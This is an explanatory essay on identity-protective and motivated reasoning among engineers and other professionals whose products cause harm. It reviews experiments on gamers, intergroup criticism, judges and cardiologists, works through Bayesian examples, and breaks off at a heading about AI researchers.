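# Identity-protective reasoning among technologists when their systems cause harm

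## What identity-protective reasoning is and how to recognise it

Identity-protective reasoning is a way of weighing evidence that protects a person's standing in a group they value, or the group's own standing. Psychologists also call it identity-protective cognition, and much of what they know about it comes from studies of Americans disagreeing over guns, climate change and nuclear waste. In principle, the idea also applies to engineers, programmers and scientists whose systems hurt people. When an aircraft crashes or a driverless car hits someone, the people who built it are often the first to explain what happened. They usually know more about the machine than anyone else, but they also belong to the profession, company and team that the explanation may disgrace.

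This makes their explanations hard to interpret. An engineer who says she doubts that her software caused a death may say so because she understands the software, because she cannot bear the conclusion, because a lawyer has told her what to say, or because nobody has shown her the data. These reasons can look identical from outside. Psychologists have argued over a version of this problem since the 1970s without settling it.

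### Reasoning towards a conclusion one wants

Identity-protective reasoning is one kind of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the standard account of how motivated reasoning works. She separated accuracy goals (the wish to get the right answer) from directional goals (the wish to get a particular answer). People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want. They assemble these into a justification and accept the answer if the justification looks good enough to persuade a neutral observer. They don't realise that a different goal would have led them to different facts. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state of mind. An engineer's sincerity is therefore not evidence that she has weighed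 the facts fairly.

In Kunda's account, however, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. An engineer motivated to defend a system therefore needs some plausible support, such as an ambiguous test result or an operator's mistake, which is usually easy to find after a complicated accident.

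In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that the goal of protecting identity drives many disputes about danger. They wanted to explain why white men in the United States fear various risks less than women and minorities do. They attributed the pattern to white men with hierarchical and individualistic outlooks, who, they argued, grow sceptical about a risk when critics call an activity central to their way of life harmful. Patterns in a study of 1,800 people fitted this account, but a correlation between outlook and fear of risk does not isolate a motive.

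### Why a profession or a product team can be the identity at stake

The theory does not require the group to be political. *When the Shot Backfires* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2025) summarises social identity theory as the view that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinct, morally good and competent. An occupation can be such a group. Professional identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to an occupation and doing its work well. Social identity threat is information implying that one's group is bad, incompetent or harmful. The claim that a product killed its users is a clear case because it attacks both the goodness and the competence of the product's makers.

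Seetahul and Greitemeyer's own experiments concern people who share a hobby, playing violent video games. Across two studies, 1,576 people read research abstracts reporting either that these games increase aggression or that they have no effect. People who seldom played them moved towards whatever the abstracts reported. Frequent players kept their view that the games do not increase aggression. The heaviest players, after reading that the games do increase it, came to believe that they reduce it. Strong prior knowledge could explain why frequent players kept their view, but it does not easily explain why the heaviest players moved further from the evidence. This result is therefore harder than most to attribute to honest doubt.

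A product team is in some ways a tighter group than a profession, because a finding of fault implicates a few people who know each other and did the work together. Groups also tend to reject criticism more strongly from outsiders than from members (the intergroup sensitivity effect), and the critics of a dangerous product are often outsiders.

Engineers have a much stronger incentive to be right about their systems than political partisans have to be right about political issues. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) argues that an ordinary citizen's belief about climate change has no meaningful effect on the climate. Being wrong does the citizen no harm, but disagreeing with friends may, so it can be rational to believe whatever the group believes. An engineer who is wrong about a braking system may kill people and lose her career. Her training may also help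 her to be accurate. In an experiment reported in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015), sitting judges showed no cultural bias when they worked through legal problems. Findings about the general public should therefore be applied to technologists with some caution.

### The arithmetic of a discounted report

Bayes' rule gives a way to say exactly what goes wrong when someone reasons like this. In its odds form the rule is:

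posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence. Kahan locates the bias in how people arrive at the likelihood ratio. A person who wants the truth bases it on the quality of the evidence, while a person protecting an identity bases it on what accepting the evidence would do to her place in the group. Confirmation bias, where people base the ratio on what they already believe, has a different cause but can produce the same answers.

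Suppose an engineer puts the odds of a design fault at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. She then reads a test report with a likelihood ratio of 6. Her odds should become 6 to 9, or 40%. If she finds reasons to think the report is weak and gives it a ratio of only 1.5, her odds become 1.5 to 9, or 14%.

A colleague might start at 1 to 36, a little under 3%, perhaps because he has seen the same part work on several earlier products. He reads the report fairly, multiplies his odds by 6, and also arrives at 1 to 6. Both will tell an investigator that there is roughly a one in seven chance of a fault, and the investigator cannot tell from that belief alone which of them bent the evidence.

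More evidence can. The last column below supposes that two further reports arrive, independent of the first and equally strong.

| Reader | Prior odds | Ratio given to each report | Odds after one report | Odds after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, reading fairly | 1 to 9 | 6 | 6 to 9 (40%) | 24 to 1 (96%) |
| Engineer, discounting | 1 to 9 | 1.5 | 1 to 6 (14%) | 3 to 8 (27%) |
| Colleague, reading fairly | 1 to 36 | 6 | 1 to 6 (14%) | 6 to 1 (86%) |

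An engineer who is honestly sceptical that their system caused harm will change their mind as good reports accumulate, but one who is discounting the evidence mostly will not. A statement made the day after an accident is therefore poor evidence of bias, and a view that has hardly changed after several good reports is much better evidence.

The example assumes that everyone knows the correct ratio is 6, but real accident reports don't state one. The engineer might know that the test rig gives false alarms, in which case 1.5 could be correct and her colleague mistaken. The reports also have to be independent, because three tests that relied on the same faulty sensor provide little more evidence than one.

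Kahan also points out that people who do not change their minds when shown evidence may have already taken it into account. He imagines an experiment in which six partisans all agree that a study of global warming deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of them have read the study before and adjusted their views, so they do not adjust them again when the experimenter shows it to them. An observer who did not know this would call them stubborn. Similarly, an engineer who saw the test data in draft has no reason to change her mind when the final version comes out.

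### Explanations that compete with bias

The colleague in the example represents the rival explanation, strong but honest priors, and people disagree about how much such priors excuse. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) lay out two positions in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. On one view, people form their convictions for reasons, so it is rational to look harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts them. On the other, people should judge the quality of evidence the same way whether or not they like its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues think experiments cannot decide which standard is right, because the question is about how people ought to reason. But they add that the first view works only if people formed their earlier beliefs soundly. By that measure, a team whose confidence rests on thousands of hours of testing has a better claim to be sceptical than one whose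 confidence rests on its own sales material.

Money and careers are harder to separate from identity. An employee who knows the product is at fault may keep quiet to protect her shares, which involves no self-deception. But a financial stake can also distort what people sincerely believe. Hutmacher and colleagues list material incentives among the goals that may trigger motivated reasoning, and report an unresolved debate about whether such goals work only through a person's self-image. Most technologists get both their salary and their sense of belonging from the same employer, and both influence them in the same direction. People who have one without the other, such as retired engineers or unpaid contributors to a software project, are more informative.

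Lawyers often advise companies facing lawsuits to admit nothing. If executives would issue the same denial whether or not they believed it, the denial is almost no evidence of what they believe.

The information may also never have reached the speaker. A chief executive who announces that there is no sign of a fault may be speaking honestly, based on everything she has been told. In that case she is not biased, and the question is who below her stopped the information and why.

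The last two explanations show why it matters to separate what people believe from what their company says in public. Executives, lawyers and press officers usually write a company's statement together, and it may not match what any of them privately thinks. Emails, test plans and bug reports that engineers write for one another are better evidence of belief, though people who expect a lawsuit write carefully. Even people answering an anonymous survey may not say what they believe. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, discusses experiments in which small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between American partisans on factual questions. One research team concluded that the gap may be more illusory than real. Kahan objects that nobody pays citizens for correct beliefs in ordinary life, so the paid answers are the artificial ones. His objection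 has less force for engineers, whose jobs do reward them for being right about machines.

### The dispute over the laboratory evidence

One well-known experiment seemed to show that skill with numbers makes people better at defending their side. If that were true, engineers would be among the last people to trust about their own failures. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked them what it showed. The table concerned either a skin cream and a rash, or crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

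The task is harder than it looks. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used a European version, with a table comparing towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms with towns that had not. Support for extremism rose in 181 of the 242 towns that relaxed their rules (75%) and in 87 of the 104 that did not (84%). A hasty reader compares only 181 with 87 and wrongly concludes that relaxing the rules made things worse.

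In the original experiment, people who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so disagreement between opposing partisans was greatest among the most numerate. The name "motivated numeracy" comes from this finding.

The reported link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning has not replicated well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that failed to, and three that had mixed results. Kahan and one of his co-authors had suggested that the failures came from small convenience samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people on five political topics, using a panel representative of the United States that one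 of the original researchers had already confirmed was suitable.

People in this study were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by the same margin whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was about 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and about 2 points in the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. The claim that skill magnifies the bias looks wrong, or at least much too strong. But a match with participants' politics still made a difference of about 8 points after the researchers controlled for what participants already believed about the topic.

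Gustafsson and colleagues found that the difficulty of the task matters too. The bias shrank only slightly when they explained how to do the calculation, but substantially when they put the percentages into the table. Part of what looks like motivated reasoning may be people falling back on their existing beliefs because the calculation is tedious.

The oldest objection in the field, as Kunda recounts, came from critics in the 1970s, who argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be a case of people finding a conclusion plausible given what they already believed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made the objection precise by examining two standard designs, which they call Outcome Switching and Party Cues. In Outcome Switching, researchers describe identical methods as leading to a welcome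 or an unwelcome conclusion. In Party Cues, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile source. Each change is meant to alter only the reader's motive, but the first also alters how believable the result is given the reader's beliefs, and the second alters how reliable the source seems. An engineer who trusts her company's crash test over a campaigner's may be protecting the company, or she may remember that the campaigner's last three claims were false.

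Several recent studies try to separate the effects of motive and prior belief. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people separately whether a policy works and whether they support it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study. Some participants knew the study's results and others did not. Both belief that the policy works and support for it biased the judgments. Hutmacher and colleagues call this only a first step, since people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works, and measuring the two separately does not remove that influence.

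Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used a neater test, which varies the order in which people learn things. Under Bayes' rule, that order should not affect what they end up believing. But a motive can colour how people read evidence only if they have the motive first. In the first study, 1,500 Americans learned which party's politicians backed a ballot measure either before or after reading a reason for or against it. The order made no difference, which counts against party loyalty as a distorting motive. In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a measure. Those who learned their side after reading the evidence were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from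 the start.

This is probably the most useful recent result for thinking about technologists, even though none of the participants were acting as technologists. Engineers who present a design to managers, regulators and customers argue for it for years before the first accident data arrive. On this evidence, the job of defending a product may distort judgment more than simply being on the team does. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that the test cannot detect wishes that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began.

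Little and Nunnari describe an experiment by Thaler in which people received a message saying that the true answer to a question was above or below their own best guess. The experiment was designed so that the direction of the message gave no clue to its reliability, yet people tended to trust messages that favoured the answer they preferred. Prior belief cannot explain that. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better. Mentioning the opposing party lowered the ratings by 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, though the figures were the same.

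By contrast, Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied a national survey that was under way when a video was unexpectedly released during Partygate, the scandal over British government gatherings during the Covid lockdowns. Even the governing party's supporters lowered their rating of the government after the release. Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when both the evidence of severe misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear. In the first weeks after a technological accident, both are often unclear.

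### Four checks for use outside the laboratory

Nobody can rerun a real case, such as a plane crash, with the evidence in a different order. The practical substitute is to ask the same four questions about each case and see what the answers rule out.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal standards of proof: did people demand more of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence of similar quality? | That the conclusion affected the weight they gave the evidence | Whether the cause was a motive or an honest prior belief |
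| Contrary knowledge held inside: did staff or documents already contradict the explanation? | That the organisation did not lack the information | Whether the person speaking had seen it |
| Treatment of critics by membership: did insiders and outsiders get different receptions for the same criticism? | That the critic's group affected the response | Whether insiders had earned more trust by being right more often |
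| What disinterested investigators concluded | Roughly how much weight the evidence deserved | Why the builders gave it a different weight, or how clear the matter was before hindsight |

Critics of a technology, like its builders, are not disinterested. Campaigners, rival firms and plaintiffs' lawyers have identities and incomes to protect, so the same checks apply to them. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan remarks that research finding the bias even among expert scientists should make people humble, unless the bias leads them to see it only in those who disagree with them.

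Evidence that people inside a company knew about a fault can also count against a diagnosis of identity-protective reasoning. An executive who read the memo about the fault, understood it and denied the fault anyway was lying, and self-deception isn't needed to explain her denial. Private messages in which engineers explained away unwelcome data to each other are better evidence of identity-protective reasoning, because the engineers did not expect a customer, a regulator or a judge to read them.

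## Experiments on threatened groups and on professionals

The record of an accident shows how people treated the evidence they received, but not how they would have treated it if it had cleared them. An experiment can test both, because the researcher writes the evidence and can reverse its conclusion while leaving the rest unchanged. Psychologists have done this with video game players and have used a similar method to test how groups respond to critics. Kahan and his colleagues ran a version with judges, and other researchers have tracked how cardiologists reacted to a warning about a device they were implanting. None of these studies asked engineers to judge harm caused by a system they had built, so applying the findings to engineers needs some justification.

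### Gamers and research on violent games

Gamers are a reasonable stand-in for engineers because they face a similar accusation, that something they enjoy and are good at makes people dangerous. Most gamers also earn nothing from games, so their denials are easier to interpret than those of employees, who may be protecting their salaries.

Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, tested how gamers respond to the claim that violent games are harmful. In one experiment, 655 German university students who had played a video game in the past year read summaries of two studies, supposedly to help choose material for a new science blog. One study concluded that violent games increase aggression and the other that they do not. One measured aggressive behaviour and the other used brain scans. The researchers varied which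 method went with which conclusion, so a general distrust of brain scans could not explain a preference for the reassuring result.

The more strongly students identified as gamers, the more harshly they rated the study that found harm (a correlation of 0.29). Identification had no relation to how they rated the reassuring study (−0.04). In their written comments, strong identifiers criticised the methods of the study that found harm more often than other students did, for example for having too few participants, but they were no more critical of the reassuring study's methods. They were not significantly more likely to call the researchers incompetent or the conclusion nonsense. Their preference for the more respectable objection fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people need a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer.

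Identification was weakly correlated with criticism of methods (0.16). It accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how often students made such criticisms.

Another objection is that strong identifiers may simply have had firmer beliefs about games to begin with. Nauroth and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which identification predicted gamers' judgments of the research even after accounting for their beliefs about violent games and how much they played. This weakens the objection, but it's still a correlation. They answer it better with an experiment that changed how threatened people felt without telling them anything new about the effects of games.

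In one experiment, 459 students worked on easy anagrams, presented as a test of verbal ability, and then read a summary of a study finding that violent games increase aggression. After the summary, some students learned that they personally had scored above average. Others learned that gamers as a group score above average and non-gamers below it. The rest got no feedback. Everyone could then comment on the violent games study.

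Among students who got no feedback, each extra point on a six-point scale of identification raised the odds of posting a purely negative comment by about 71%. The link disappeared among students who had just heard that gamers are clever. Praise for the individual made students less likely to post negative comments overall, but did not weaken the link with identification. Psychologists call the praise for gamers "group affirmation", which means reminding people of their group's merits in an area unrelated to the threat. Whether gamers are good at anagrams has no bearing on whether violent games cause aggression, so prior knowledge can't easily explain why this praise changed students' behaviour.

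The affirmation changed how likely students were to post, but it had no significant effect on how they rated the study, whether they clicked "dislike", or what their comments contained. Students who identified strongly as gamers and had heard good news about gamers still thought the study was bad, but apparently felt less need to say so. If engineers behave the same way, those who feel respected after an accident may argue less in public but remain just as unconvinced.

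Nauroth and colleagues also note that gamers may have had a strategic reason to comment, since research on aggression could lead to sales bans. Engineers also have strategic reasons to defend their work, usually stronger ones.

Seetahul and Greitemeyer tried to measure whether people change their beliefs, which is separate from whether they complain. They worried that participants would guess the study's purpose if asked directly, before and after seeing research, whether violent games cause aggression. So they described a typical player in six scenarios that varied the violence of the game and the hours of play. For example, a player with a 35% chance of reacting aggressively to an insult then plays a very violent game for six hours. Participants estimated the player's chance of reacting aggressively afterwards, and the researchers fitted a line to each person's six answers. A rising line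 meant the person believed that violent games increase aggression, and a falling line meant they believed the games reduce it.

The researchers scored each participant's violent gaming by adding up the days per week spent on each of three genres, for a total from 0 to 21. The average was about 6. In the first experiment, 788 people read the abstracts of two real papers, which either both found harm from violent games or both found no harm. Among those who read that the games do harm, people who scored 0 to 6 moved towards that view, those who scored 7 to 15 did not move detectably, and those who scored 16 or more moved away from it.

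A well-informed gamer might recognise flaws in real papers, so the second experiment, with another 788 people, used invented ones whose methods were identical whether they reported harm or no effect. Heavy players again moved away from the claim of harm, this time from a score of 9 upwards. Light players, the comparison group expected to be open-minded, did not move significantly towards the claim. They shifted only when the papers reported no effect, so their openness replicated less well than the heavy players' resistance.

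The measure is also noisy. In both experiments, people's scores before reading correlated at only 0.11 with their scores afterwards. The papers shifted opinion far too little to explain that, so much of the change in any one person's score was probably chance. Averages over hundreds of people can still be informative, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the evidence had backfired on a particular gamer. The main analysis also fits a straight line through all the participants, so the estimate for the heaviest players depends partly on everyone else's answers.

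The science of violent games is also disputed. Seetahul and Greitemeyer found three published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) to use on each side. A gamer who reads two abstracts reporting harm and knows about the papers on the other side has good grounds for not changing his mind. Seetahul and Greitemeyer accept this, and also that years of playing without becoming violent may seem to a gamer like better evidence than an abstract. The best sign of a motive is therefore that the heaviest players moved away from the evidence. Seetahul and Greitemeyer suggest that the researchers themselves may be a defensive group, given how long the two camps have failed to agree.

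An engineer is in a similar position when the first report of a fault arrives. She has thousands of hours of experience with the system, nearly all uneventful, and has never seen what the report describes. But uneventful experience is weak evidence about rare failures. If a fault kills one user in ten million, almost everyone who knows the product well will have seen it work perfectly, just as they would have if the fault didn't exist. So even if that experience feels convincing, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

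### Criticism from outsiders

The gamers were responding to written research by strangers, but warnings about a technology often come from an identifiable person, such as a colleague, a customer or a journalist. Experiments show that people's responses depend partly on whether that person belongs to their group.

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read a script in which either an Australian or a foreigner criticised or praised Australia. Participants took criticism surprisingly well from an Australian but were defensive when it came from a foreigner. Students reacted the same way to criticism of students. Hornsey and colleagues called this difference the intergroup sensitivity effect, and found that it arose because people saw the insider's criticism as more legitimate and constructive.

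Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether the participants' reactions could be defended on the grounds that insiders usually know more. They varied how much experience of Australia the foreign critic had, and found that more experience did not help the critic. Reactions depended instead on whether people thought the critic meant to be constructive. Inexperience could, however, damage an insider's standing as a critic. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, similarly found that the quality of the argument affected how people responded to critics from inside the group but not to those from outside.

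If that finding holds for engineers, it's a serious problem, because an outside safety researcher can't get them to listen by doing better work. They would resemble the discounting engineer from the worked example of Bayes' rule, who gave every report the same low likelihood ratio. But engineers can check an argument in ways that Australians reading about Australia can't. If an outsider supplies a test that makes the brakes fail every time, the engineers can run it themselves and get the same result no matter who employs her. The finding probably applies better to criticism that requires judgment, such as a claim that a warning is confusing or that a product is bad for teenagers.

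Most of the early studies asked people for their opinions, which required no sacrifice from them. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre tested whether people would give something up to answer a critic. They showed University of Wyoming students a comment saying that students there lacked culture and diversity, attributed either to a fellow student or to a student at a rival university in Colorado. The students then had five minutes to divide between writing a reply and solving anagrams. Those who thought the critic was from Colorado spent 129 seconds on their reply and solved 3.7 anagrams, while the others spent 90 seconds and solved 5.2.

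Four more experiments changed the groups, the competing task or the students' state of mind. In the second, the students were German and the comment was about Europeans. In the last two, some students first wrote about a value that mattered to their university, as a group affirmation.

| Experiment | Competing task | Seconds replying to an insider | Seconds replying to an outsider | Effect size (d) |
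|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (118 students) | Anagrams | 90 | 129 | 0.64 |
| 2 (153 students) | Watching a funny cartoon | 116 | 138 | 0.32 |
| 3 (123 students) | Anagrams, with a prize draw | 115 | 123 | 0.14 |
| 4 (128 students), no affirmation | Anagrams | 120 | 160 | 0.50 |
| 4, after affirmation | Anagrams | 138 | 119 | −0.30 |
| 5 (134 students), no affirmation | Anagrams | 103 | 122 | 0.28 |
| 5, after affirmation | Anagrams | 140 | 128 | −0.20 |

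The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The pooled d for the results without affirmation is 0.36. The effect was smallest when each solved anagram earned a ticket in a draw for a $30 gift card, which is mildly encouraging for workplaces, where people are paid to get other things done. The benefit of affirmation was clear in the fourth experiment, not statistically significant in the fifth, and significant when Thürmer and colleagues combined the two.

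Across the experiments, the critic's group membership had a much larger effect on whether students attacked the critic (0.50) than on how far they disagreed with the criticism (0.22). In the first experiment, they disagreed with the criticism equally, whoever had made it. As with the gamers, affirmation reduced the effort people put into a rebuttal without significantly reducing the hostility to the outsider in what they wrote. A company that insults a journalist may therefore have judged the substance of her complaint much as it would have judged an employee's. Whether anyone opened an investigation would be better evidence of how the company treated the complaint.

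*Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) summarises five experiments, with 787 participants in total, in which people spent more money to punish a critic from outside their group than one from inside it.

Researchers still dispute why people treat outside critics worse than critics from their own group. The usual explanation is that people are defending their group. The alternative is that they apply a rule of manners to everyone, that one should criticise only one's own group. The two explanations lead to different predictions about bystanders. Someone defending their own group should not care when a stranger criticises a group that neither of them belongs to, but someone following the rule should still disapprove.

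Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, describe earlier experiments in which British participants, who had nothing to defend, preferred Australians to foreigners as critics of Australia. They then tested 808 ethnic Dutch adults. Participants read about a man with either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name who had put up a poster saying that either the Dutch or refugees were the problem. They agreed with the Dutch man less when he blamed refugees (2.96 on a seven-point scale) than when he blamed the Dutch (3.75), whereas people favouring their own group should have preferred him whichever poster he put up. Overall, participants preferred a man who blamed his own group, with an effect size of 0.36. The test is imperfect, since the man with the Middle Eastern name was a native of the Netherlands and not a refugee, and the preference was weaker in his case.

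Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, report the strongest evidence against the group-defence explanation, although they expected to confirm part of it. They point out that most of the classic studies had too few participants to reliably detect effects of a realistic size, so they ran a larger, preregistered experiment. They predicted that bystanders might express disapproval of an outside critic, but that only committed members of the criticised group would give something up to act on it. The intergroup sensitivity effect appeared, but it was even larger among bystanders, in their actions as well as their words. People were also more sensitive to criticism of another group than to criticism of their own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were mainly protecting themselves.

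Another explanation is that people have good reason to find insiders' criticism more credible, because an insider who criticises her own group is usually acting against her interests. An engineer who says that her own company's product is unsafe risks her job and friendships, so she is unlikely to say it unless she believes it. A competitor might say it whether or not it were true. In Bayesian terms, the engineer's statement has a higher likelihood ratio, so even someone with no loyalties and no concern for manners should give it more weight. This can't explain why the quality of an outsider's argument made no difference, but it could explain a fair amount of the other results.

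All this weakens one of the four checks, which compares how a group treats critics from inside and outside. A development team that dismisses an outside researcher but listens to a colleague who makes the same point may be protecting itself, or it may be reacting as uninvolved people would. A comparison group makes the check more useful. If engineers at unrelated companies take the outside researcher seriously and only the product's makers do not, neither manners nor the researcher's credentials can easily explain the difference.

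Few studies have looked for the effect in workplaces. Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, asked 452 people to imagine that their company had bought a smaller one and that a colleague called Alex complained about the company's culture and leadership. Participants reacted considerably more negatively when Alex came from the acquired firm than when Alex came from their own (an effect size of 0.71). They also thought that an Alex from the acquired firm had less right to complain and was less well informed. This is partly reasonable, because someone who arrived with the acquisition has less experience of the company. A second experiment, with 587 people, found the same preference for insiders whether the company had bought the firm to grow or to benefit from its expertise. Liang and colleagues suggest that engineers might treat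 a marketing department's ideas about a product as outside criticism, but they did not test this.

At least one experiment tested how people respond to criticism of their real workplace. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, reports that Hornsey's team asked 200 health professionals about criticisms of their hospital. Half believed the critic had worked there for three weeks, and half believed it was 18 years. The criticisms were identical, but the newcomer's carried less weight. This is a problem for engineering organisations because a new employee may notice a hazard that everyone else has got used to. New employees are also more likely to misunderstand what they see, so some of this caution is reasonable.

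Liang and colleagues also review what makes outside critics more welcome. Critics are better received when they describe specific behaviour instead of giving a general verdict, praise something else about the group, or admit to a similar problem in their own group. Making clear that the criticism applies only to some members does not help. An accident investigator can easily be specific, but someone whose relative died in the accident has no similar problem to admit to and may not want to offer praise.

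### Judges on and off their own ground

Judges, unlike gamers and students, have professional training in setting their loyalties aside, and an experiment by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues suggests that the training works. The researchers gave the same problems in interpreting a statute to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. They kept the wording of the law the same but varied details to make a defendant sympathetic to one political side or the other. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who had left reusable water containers in the desert were guilty of littering. In one version the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in the other they were for construction workers.

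Members of the public tended to read the statute in whichever way suited their cultural outlook. Judges and lawyers did not, but law students were almost as biased as the public. When asked about contested matters outside the law, such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, the judges divided along cultural lines like everyone else.

Kahan and his colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people against identity-protective reasoning, but only when they reason about law. They attribute this to the way a profession teaches its members to recognise what kind of problem they face and which of its features matter. A judge who reads about the water containers sees a question about what it means to discard something, and treats the politics of the people who left them there as irrelevant. She has no such habit when she thinks about climate change, because her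 training never taught her what to ignore there.

The experiment doesn't show that training caused the difference. The researchers compared students, lawyers and judges at a single point in time, and people who can't put their politics aside may be less likely to become judges. Nothing depended on the answers, either. But the same judges answered both the legal and the non-legal questions, so general fair-mindedness can't explain the contrast between the two.

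Engineers, too, are probably fair about their own field in some cases. An engineer calculating the load on a bridge should get the same answer whether or not she likes the politician who commissioned it. But many of the questions that follow an accident are about people and fall outside her training, such as whether a pilot will recognise a failure within a few seconds or whether a recommendation algorithm makes teenagers unhappy. A programmer who answers such a question is in the position of a judge talking about climate change, and she may not notice, because the product is hers and she is used to being the expert on it.

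The judges also never had to defend their profession. Their political identity might have misled them, but being a good judge meant resisting it. When an engineer considers whether her design killed someone, her professional identity is at stake, because she may have to accept that she did her job badly. Her training helps her assess the evidence but also gives her a reason to dislike what it may show. A comparable experiment would show judges evidence that one of their own rulings had sent an innocent person to prison. It's hard to predict how they would do. Some professionals take pride in finding their own mistakes, and admitting one might protect their identity instead of threatening it.

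### Cardiologists and the stent warning

Doctors who implant a device are in a position closer to the engineer's. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a blocked artery. Drug-eluting stents, which came into wide use in the early 2000s, also release a drug that stops the artery from narrowing again. In 2006 researchers reported that these stents might carry a higher risk of blood clots long after the operation, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued a public statement about the possible risk. Doctors could still use the older bare-metal stents. Cardiologists had chosen the new stents for many patients, though they had designed neither kind, and the warning implied that some of those choices had done harm.

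*Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News* (Staats, KC and Gino, 2018) analysed about 147,000 choices between the two kinds of stent by 399 doctors. The doctors used drug-eluting stents less after the warning, but the more experienced ones cut back less. The researchers interpreted this as belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite new evidence against it.

A Harvard investigation found that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the stent paper, had committed research misconduct in work behind four other papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. The investigation concerned data from behavioural studies, while the stent paper uses records of medical procedures. It is unclear who obtained and prepared those records, and until that is known, the result deserves less weight than its size suggests.

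Even with perfect data, the finding would be ambiguous. An experienced cardiologist may cut back less because she is attached to her past decisions, because she already used the new stents mainly on patients who gained the most from them, or because she is relying on how well her own patients have done. Relying on their results would be an honest mistake, since the extra risk was so small that even a doctor who treated many patients would struggle to detect it among them.

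Records of choices alone can't separate these explanations, but records of patients' outcomes can help. Avdic and colleagues (2024), in *Do responses to news matter?*, used Swedish data that linked the two. They measured how quickly each cardiologist changed their use of drug-eluting stents in response to news about the stents, then compared patients' outcomes. The slow responders' patients had fewer complications, seemingly in part because these cardiologists were better at deciding when to use the new stents. The researchers found that differences in which patients the cardiologists treated did not explain the result.

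Later evidence about the stents also makes the doctors who responded slowly look more reasonable. Researchers using the Swedish national registry reported in 2007 that patients with drug-eluting stents had a higher long-term risk of death. In 2009, with more patients and longer follow-up, they found no overall difference. A doctor who stopped using the stents at the first warning would have acted on evidence that only partly held up.

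The Swedish study does not refute the American one. Slow responders in Sweden were not necessarily the most experienced doctors, and a doctor can be both stubborn and skilled. But the study does show that slowness to react to bad news isn't enough to establish bias, even in professionals with a reputation to protect, because the slow doctors seem to have known something relevant.

Researchers could run a similar study on engineers. Many companies keep records of reported defects, including who disputed each report and whether it turned out to be right. If the engineers who were slowest to accept reports were usually vindicated, their slowness would seem to come from knowledge. If they were slow to accept reports only about components they had designed, and were wrong about those more often than about other people's, it would look much more like identity-protective reasoning. An experiment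 could remove some of the remaining doubt by giving engineers the same incident report with either their own product's name or a competitor's. Engineers know their own product better, which could also affect their answers, so the report would need to describe a fault that both products were equally likely to have.

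## What surveys and interviews show about technologists

The experiments mostly tested people who do not build technology. Surveys and interviews include people who do, but respondents are usually asked about a technology in general rather than a failure they may have caused. Many of these studies report a gap between technologists and the public, or between technologists with different kinds of employer, but the gaps are hard to explain.

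### AI researchers and the public

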